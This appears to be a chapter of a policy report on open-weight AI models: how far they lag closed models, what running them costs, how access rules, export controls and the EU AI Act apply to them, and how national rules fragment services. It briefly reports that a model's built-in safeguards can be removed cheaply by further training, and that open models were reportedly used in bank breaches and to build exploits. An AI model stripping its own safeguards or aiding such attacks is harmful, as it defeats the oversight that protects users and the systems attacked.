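On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. The best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

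Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap on hacking tasks at six months or more. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The few months' lag between open and closed models matters little for the companion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both can handle software tasks that take a skilled person up to eight hours, while sending a friend money for a ticket takes a minute.

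Hardware is the bigger obstacle. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters, and the usual format takes two bytes for each:

295 billion × 2 bytes = 590 GB

Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, gives Hy3's download size as 598 GB, or 300 GB compressed. A good gaming graphics card holds 24 to 32 GB, so Hy3 needs a server with several data-centre chips. Eight of them at, say, $2 an hour each would cost about $11,500 a month running around the clock.

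Models small enough to run on a single graphics chip are weaker than larger ones. Mozilla found that the best open model of any size scored three points below the top of a similar index, the best for a single server ten points below, and the best for a single graphics chip 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models for consumer hardware matched the leading systems within a year.

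### Which mechanisms lose their target

| Mechanism | Agent on the user's own computer | Agent on a rented computer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or order against the provider | No target | No target |
| Geoblock | Nobody to impose it | The cloud company could refuse customers from country B |
| Network block | Useless once the user has the files | Would hit the cloud company's other customers |
| App stores and payment firms | No app to remove, no subscription to stop | No subscription, only an ordinary cloud bill |
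| Checks by the service entered | Work, but the agent can look like the customer | Work, and the data-centre address is a clue |
| Duties on business users | Work | Work |
| Rules for cloud companies | Do not apply | Work if the company has a local presence |
| Liability of the person who runs the agent | Works if that person is in country B | Works if that person is in country B |

Downloadable models weaken the under-16 rule most. The rule forbids providers to offer companions to children, but nobody offered this one to the 15-year-old, who built it. Country B could punish the child or the parents, but it would first have to find out what was on the family computer. It could much more easily act against an adult who runs a companion for 200 teenagers from a server in a spare room, because that adult is a provider whom its police can reach.

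The bank rule is easier to enforce on these agents, because they still need access to the bank's systems. A home-made agent has no company to list on country B's register of signing keys, but the bank could let customers register keys for their own agents, since it already knows who they are and where they live. A customer who doesn't register a key can let the agent work in the browser, where the bank may not notice it, but the customer would then be the one breaking the rule.

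A business that runs the agent itself can even be easier to regulate. If the company in Milan sorts its job applications with an open model on its own machines, it holds the logs. Under the AI Act, it also becomes the provider of the system it has built and takes on the heavier duties of a provider of high-risk software.

American politicians have also pressed businesses that use Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had imposed no general ban on them by mid-October and relied partly on purchasing bans. In November two House committees criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, for using the models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from all three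 companies.

The weak point is that a business may not know which model it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The law is least settled on liability for accidents. If a hobbyist's agent accidentally enters a government portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, hacking laws and Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence may both fail to cover the hobbyist. A state that wants to cover such accidents would have to impose a duty of care on whoever deploys an agent.

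### Rules for cloud companies

A cloud company usually can't see what its customers run, but it knows who pays. Country B could require cloud companies with local offices to check customers' identities and to name the customer when a bank reports an intrusion from one of their machines. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers in January 2024, but the proposal never took effect.

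The department took a different approach in a rule in force since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that American export controls use. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rates about 15,800:

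12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Eight rented chips come to about 1% of that. The rule may slow a company that wants to train a model or serve millions of people, but it doesn't affect someone running one agent. It also abolished an export-control category for model weights. The government had never enforced that category, which, as Just Security points out, covered only closed models.

### Hosting sites and withdrawn models

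A state could also act against the sites that distribute the weights. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, so the EU could fine it as it fines any local company. It is much less clear what such a site must check. According to War on the Rocks, nobody in the United States is currently responsible for harm from hosting or publishing an open-weight model. An order to remove a model would also have to cover several sites. Tencent, for example, put Hy3 on the Chinese site ModelScope the same day as on Hugging Face.

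Copies of a downloadable model can stay available after its developer withdraws it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it under a licence that let them share it, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also get round a model's built-in safeguards by training it further. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

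Withdrawing a model still has some effect, because law-abiding companies stop offering it, casual users don't look for a copy, and the developer releases no improved version. The size of the effect depends on how the model is used. A hacking tool becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. An AI companion from 2026 will be just as good in 2030, so withdrawing its model has little effect on anyone who kept the files.

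### Licences that exclude countries

Some developers use licence terms to exclude certain countries. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image model Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 vision models (2024) or Llama 4 (2025) to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could use products that others built on the models.

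These clauses do little to keep a model out of Europe, because only the copyright owner can enforce them and Tencent has no obvious reason to sue an individual user in France. They mainly help the developer argue that it never put the model on the European market.

Developers of downloadable models can also move the legal burden onto European companies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A Berlin start-up could then have to document a model that it did not train. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

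In July 2026, however, Tencent released Hy3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes no country. A European user thanked the company on the model's page for removing the block.

### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act treats open-source systems and open-source models separately. According to EOLE, a European forum on open-source law, the Act exempts a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, does something the Act bans, or falls under the transparency rules, which cover chatbots. A programmer who publishes a companion chatbot under such a licence therefore still has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

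The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three duties from which developers of open-source general-purpose models can be exempt: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, licences that allow only research, or that require large users to negotiate separate terms, don't qualify for the exemptions.

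The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The strongest open models have very probably passed that threshold. Their developers must meet the full set of duties, including appointing a representative, but many are in China, and the Commission would have as much trouble collecting fines from them as Italy had with Clearview.

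People who modify a model rarely take on its developer's duties. They do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Where nobody knows the original figure, the test for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Suppose someone spends $3,000 on removing safeguards, at $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

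1,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²¹

That is roughly 1/1,500 of the threshold. The test spares thousands of harmless projects from paperwork, but it also leaves the person who makes a model dangerous with no obligations under these rules.

### Do access rules still bind?

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Another view is that open weights have made national access rules unenforceable, because nobody can recall the files, anyone can remove the safeguards, and a ban mostly stops people who obey bans.

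The opposing view is that most people will never run a model themselves. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of those who do. Figures on the popularity of open models don't show how many there are, because they mix hosted and self-run use. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, were open, but all of that use was hosted. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Just Security, but one company's automated system can download the same model a thousand times.

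Indirect evidence suggests that most use will stay hosted. In a SlashData survey, only 51% of developers who used open models ran them in finished products, and even these professionals commonly complained about deployment, maintenance and cost. A server is also far cheaper per person when hundreds of people share it, which gives hosted services a lasting advantage for large models.

In the earlier example, the network block stops 882,000 people and 118,000 get past it. The number who get past would double only if about 13% of the people it stops built and ran their own agents. That seems unlikely in 2026.

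An average is of very little use to a state enforcing rules against rare but serious harm. Several large South Korean banks were breached in late September and early October 2026. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. One person with such tools is enough to cause serious harm, and only the bank's own defences can prevent it.

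Open weights may weaken the under-16 rule more by helping new companies start than by letting people build agents at home. A two-person firm in a third country can now offer a companion without training a model or asking Anthropic or OpenAI for access. When country B blocks one such firm, another can open with the same model under a new name, and the 15-year-old only has to find its website.

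## How services and rules divide along national lines

Country B may struggle to keep up with small companion firms that reopen under new names. Large providers are easier to influence, but some will decide that serving country B is not worth the trouble. If many states make access rules, the same agent may be sold in one country, unavailable in another and altered in a third, which is usually called fragmentation.

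### Three kinds of fragmentation

Services fragment when a product is missing from some countries or works differently there. Rules fragment when one company owes different or contradictory duties to several states. Technical systems fragment when an agent that works with banks in one country can't work with banks in another, for instance because those banks don't recognise its signing key.

| Mechanism | What it mainly divides | How |
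|---|---|---|
| Laws that reach foreign providers | Rules | A provider owes duties to every state where it has users |
| Shield laws in the host state | Rules | Obeying country B may cause trouble in country A |
| Geoblocks, network blocks, app-store removals | Services | Users in one country lose the product |
| Export orders by the host state | Services | Users everywhere else lose it |
| Duty to open a local office | Services | Small providers stay away |
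| National registers of approved agents | Technical systems | Banks accept only the keys on their own state's list |

Uncollected fines do little to divide services along national lines. 4chan owes Ofcom over half a million pounds, but people in Britain can still open the site. Blocks and registers are better at changing what users and providers can do, which is also why they split the market.

Payment apps have already been through a technical split. When Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, the certificates that British apps showed to banks under the EU's payments directive stopped working. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had to change its rules so that British banks could accept another kind of certificate from British apps. Firms needed approval in the EU to keep reaching accounts there, even though their software had not changed.

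### Withdrawals and late launches

Besides the four fined providers that geoblocked Britain, the best-known service to leave is Imgur, an American image-sharing site. On 10 September 2025 the ICO, the British privacy regulator, told Imgur's owner, MediaLab, that it intended to fine the company. Twenty days later Imgur blocked British visitors. Imgur pictures embedded in other websites also disappeared, according to the BBC's *Imgur blocks access to UK users after regulator warned of fine*.

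The ICO's *Statement* (2025) called Imgur's block on British users a commercial decision and warned that leaving the UK would not excuse earlier breaches. In February 2026 the regulator fined Imgur's owner, MediaLab, £247,590, mainly because Imgur had never checked its users' ages. MediaLab accepted the provisional findings and promised to fix the problems if it ever restored British access, according to the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The ICO steps up on protecting children online* (2026), thinks the timing "clearly reflected the seriousness of the regulator's findings".

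Both descriptions can be true. Imgur could have stayed in Britain by adding age checks. But the law created the cost of compliance, and in the earlier model a provider leaves when that cost exceeds what the market is worth. Imgur had served Britain for years and left within three weeks of a warning, so it very probably would have stayed without the rule. The fine itself probably did not cause the exit, since leaving could not cancel it.

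#### Siri AI

The same question is harder to answer for Apple's new assistant, Siri AI. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators read the law as requiring the company to let any assistant read private data and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had proposed giving rival assistants the same abilities more safely through an intermediary program called Trusted System Agent, and wanted 18 months to phase it in.

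The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

Siri AI is available to EU users on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, and the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad systems under the DMA but not those two. This supports Apple, because it makes an unfinished product, the explanation suggested by mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), unlikely to account for the whole delay. The article's argument that Apple could have launched without some extras, as Google does with Gemini, is stronger, because it means Apple had options between full compliance and no launch. According to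 van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as a way to put pressure on Brussels and considers about five more months the best case.

The rule probably caused some delay, and Apple's bargaining may well have lengthened it. The EU wanted every assistant to work equally well with an iPhone, but for now its iPhone users have fewer assistants than Americans do. Apple also does not let European app developers test Siri AI features for the iPhone.

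| Service | What happened | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Probably on time |
| News on Facebook and Instagram | Meta blocked it in Canada from August 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law | Would have stayed |
| Imgur | Left Britain in September 2025 | Would very probably have stayed |
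| Siri AI on iPhones | Withheld from the EU in 2026 | Probably earlier, date uncertain |
| Personalised agents in Doubao and Qwen | Closed in China in July 2026 as the companion measures took effect | Unclear, since they may have earned little |
| Claude | Not sold in China | Still missing, because Anthropic chooses not to sell there |

### Regional versions and substitutes

Companies can also sell a different product in each country. Siri AI is missing from China as well as the EU (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). China requires providers to register public chatbots with the authorities, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in Chinese iPhones. The same iPhone model could then answer a political question differently in China than elsewhere. Also in February 2025, Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's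 R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. Some developers use licences to keep their models out of Europe.

Rieger (2026) wrote in a Canadian account, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, that the American order of June 2026 "sent shockwaves through tech". But nobody seems to have published figures on how many foreign customers switched to other models. Open models were gaining users before June, and Switzerland's public universities had released their own open model, Apertus, in September 2025. The pressure on customers eased once Anthropic again had a Fable model on general sale.

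In October 2026 China consulted on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls, and the EU and Canada issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance, according to Buza and Taha.

### When one market's rules spread

Strict rules don't always divide services along national lines. Companies sometimes adopt the EU's rules everywhere because keeping one version of a product is cheaper than keeping several. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect", and her 2012 article and 2020 book set out five conditions for it.

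| Condition | What it requires | How agents fare |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving costs more than complying | The EU usually meets it, though Apple held back Siri AI anyway |
| Regulatory capacity | Expertise, and sanctions that hurt | Strong against OpenAI, weak against a provider with nothing in Europe |
| Strict standards | The market has the toughest rule | Not for companions: the AI Act mostly requires disclosure, while China bars intimate ones for minors |
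| Inelastic targets | A company can't escape by moving | Mostly met, since the rules follow the user, but the user can appear to move with a VPN |
| Non-divisibility | One version is cheaper than several | Depends on which part of the agent the rule affects |

The last condition matters most for agents. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, so a rule on training data or safety testing tends to affect the product everywhere, but rules on who may use the finished agent are easy to apply country by country. In January 2026, X applied one limit on Grok's image tool worldwide and another only where the images were illegal.

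Privacy law has a similar record. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms to its American ones, out of the GDPR's reach.

Country B's under-16 rule is therefore unlikely to spread by itself. The companion's provider already asks users for their country at sign-up, and it would lose teenage subscribers everywhere if it applied the limit worldwide. Legal risk in its largest market could still persuade it to do so. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, after American parents had sued the company over harm to their children. The bank rule is more likely to spread, because once a provider has built a system that signs requests, signing all of them is simpler than signing only those to country B's banks.

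### A model of governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, a 2025 article, treat the subject as a game between governments and companies. It has three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology inside its own borders.
2. Companies comply, withdraw or evade. Evading means moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving the original market. Google scanned books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and let Europeans search the results.
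3. The government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

Within one country, the game can end with no rule, locally adapted products, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving. The article then extends the game to governments that react to each other. A small state may attract companies with light rules and share in their profits while other states bear the harm. The article gives Ireland's position inside the EU as an example. The outcome of the wider game depends largely on how far governments disagree and how much a company loses when it can't sell one product everywhere.

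| Outcome | When it arises | Example in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and states put up with some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Division is costly and states can bridge their differences | Competition law |
| One market's rules everywhere | Division is costly and other states have no strong objection | Apple's move to USB-C chargers |
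| Fragmentation | States insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation in AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think governments consider AI too important to accept another state's rules, but that the drawbacks of acting alone may push friendly states into blocs. China's export consultation and the American order fit this prediction. The suggestion that the United States and Europe might align against China looks weaker after the visa bans and the fight over platform rules.

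The article sorts outcomes but gives the players no numerical payoffs, so it can't show how large a market must be before a company stays. It also treats a law's wider reach as a strong deterrent to evasion. The Clearview and 4chan cases suggest this holds mainly for companies with something to lose locally. In the earlier model, a wider law increases the number of providers that owe a fine, *F*, but doesn't raise *p*, the chance of collecting it.

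Downloadable models may also weaken the pressure to harmonise national rules. Much of a company's loss in a divided market comes from having fewer customers to spread training costs over, and a firm that starts from someone else's open model has hardly any training costs.

### What division costs

Two kinds of estimate exist, and neither measures access rules for agents. Economists from the OECD and the World Trade Organization published the broadest estimate in 2025. They estimated how rules on sending data abroad affect trade costs and people's trust in foreign services, then used the results in a model of the world economy. In the model, world output would fall by about 4.5% if every country fully restricted data flows, and by about 1% if the world divided into geopolitical blocs. Output would rise by about 1.8% if every country allowed data to leave under safeguards. Abolishing the rules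 would reduce output because people would trust foreign services less.

The ranking is more believable than the figures. The extreme cases are far outside anything the economists could observe, and the results depend heavily on how much trust they assume the rules create. Economic output also doesn't measure most of what a government wants from an under-16 rule.

The other kind of estimate covers a single law. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) followed about 4 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Around a third of them left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Users lost many apps they would have liked, though most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The study had no comparable store unaffected by the GDPR, so other changes at Google could explain part of the drop. It also didn't estimate the value of better privacy.

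Neither estimate shows who pays, but a simple example can. Suppose a provider could sell in 27 countries, of which 12 are worth 1 million a year each and 15 are worth 0.2 million each. Complying with each separate set of rules costs 0.3 million, and every country can keep out providers that don't comply. If the countries form blocs, they form three, each with four high-value countries and five low-value ones.

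| Arrangement | Countries served | Earnings after compliance, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national rules | 12 | 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 |
| Three blocs, all open to the provider | 27 | 15 − 0.9 = 14.1 |
| Three blocs, one closed to the provider | 18 | 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 |
| Mutual recognition | 27 | 15 − 0.3 = 14.7 |

With separate rules, all 15 small countries lose the service, even if their rules are reasonable. Most of the gain comes from grouping countries, and going from three sets of rules to one adds only 0.6 million. Exclusion from a single bloc costs 4.7 million. A provider a hundred times larger would serve all 27 countries under separate rules and spend about 0.5% of its earnings on compliance, compared with 30% for the small provider. This supports the argument in Völkerrechtsblog that divergent rules burden mid-sized and new firms most.

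### Three arrangements for agents

#### Separate national markets

Each state could approve agents for its own users, banks and shops, and require providers to have a local office. It would then have a company to fine and logs to inspect. People in small countries would lose the most, along with small providers and anyone with ties to more than one country. A nurse from country B who works in country A might find that the agent that pays her bills in A can't access her bank account in B.

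Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that services and rules are dividing along national lines. China's companion measures require filing with a provincial office, and the American order cut off foreigners by nationality. Rules for children are also diverging. For October alone, Buza and Taha record a Turkish regulation that bars under-15s from social networks, a Greek law with the same limit, and a Hungarian bill that would shut out under-13s and restrict accounts up to 16. The Greek law relies on a national app, KidsWallet, to prove age. A provider that wants to follow all three would need more than one age limit and possibly different software for each country.

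#### Blocs with shared credentials

Alternatively, groups of states could accept the same proof of who runs an agent. The EU does this for payment apps, where a firm approved in one member state can work in the others. EU law also requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet around the end of 2026 and to accept other states' wallets. An agent could eventually show a bank in Lisbon a permission that its user signed with a Finnish wallet, though the EU did not design the wallets for agents.

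Members of a bloc share a sanction, because a provider struck off in one country loses access to the whole bloc. Malta's decision would therefore hurt a provider as much as Germany's. Outsiders lose access, as British payment firms did, and a country that belongs to no bloc may have to adopt a bloc's rules without a vote on them. Services might also divide by company instead of by country. Visa, Google and OpenAI back competing schemes for agent payments, and a shop that supports only one of them excludes agents that can't use it.

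#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, country B accepts country A's approval of a provider as good enough, although the two keep their own laws. Financial regulators have done this for years. An agreement between Britain and Switzerland, in force since January 2026, lets firms in each country serve certain clients in the other while their home regulator supervises them. For agents, it could work like this:

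1. Country A's regulator checks the provider and puts its signing key on a public register.
2. Country B's banks accept any key on that register.
3. If the agent causes harm, country B's regulator sends the evidence to country A's, which can fine the provider or strike it off.
4. If country A does nothing, country B stops accepting its register.

Unlike the other two arrangements, this one gives country B a regulator with power over the provider where the provider is based. Hardly anyone loses access. The danger, which Lancieri and colleagues describe, is that providers settle wherever supervision is weakest, leaving country B's customers dependent on a regulator they can't vote out.

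Recognition of other countries' financial rules is also limited and fragile. The British–Swiss agreement mostly covers business and wealthy clients, not ordinary savers. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over wider EU–Swiss relations, and Switzerland responded by banning EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. Völkerrechtsblog suggests copying the EU's system of recognising other countries' privacy laws, but the EU's highest court struck down two decisions recognising US privacy protections, in 2015 and 2020.

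There have been proposals on agents in 2026 but no agreement. The bank rule is a better candidate for agreement than the age limit on companions, because nearly every state wants to know who is moving money. Country A can't certify that a companion obeys country B's age limit if country A's own law lets 15-year-olds use it.

### Division as a price worth paying

Some people see much of this as democracy at work. Voters disagree about children, speech and privacy, and a product that is the same everywhere imposes one answer on all of them, usually the company's or its home state's. The economist Dani Rodrik argues that countries can't fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics, and should accept less integration if necessary. Regnier's remark that EU law is "non-negotiable" reflects this view. Ofcom's American opponents partly share it, since they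 accept that states may regulate within their own borders.

The argument is strongest when a legislature has openly debated a rule and people can repeal it. It does not support Russia's blocking of WhatsApp. It is weaker for small democracies, whose voters may choose an age limit and then lose access to the whole product. It also applies to only some of the division. Countries can reasonably differ on whether a 15-year-old may have an AI companion, but few voters have a view on the format of an agent's signature, and a country that invents its own format makes agents harder to use without giving anyone more say.
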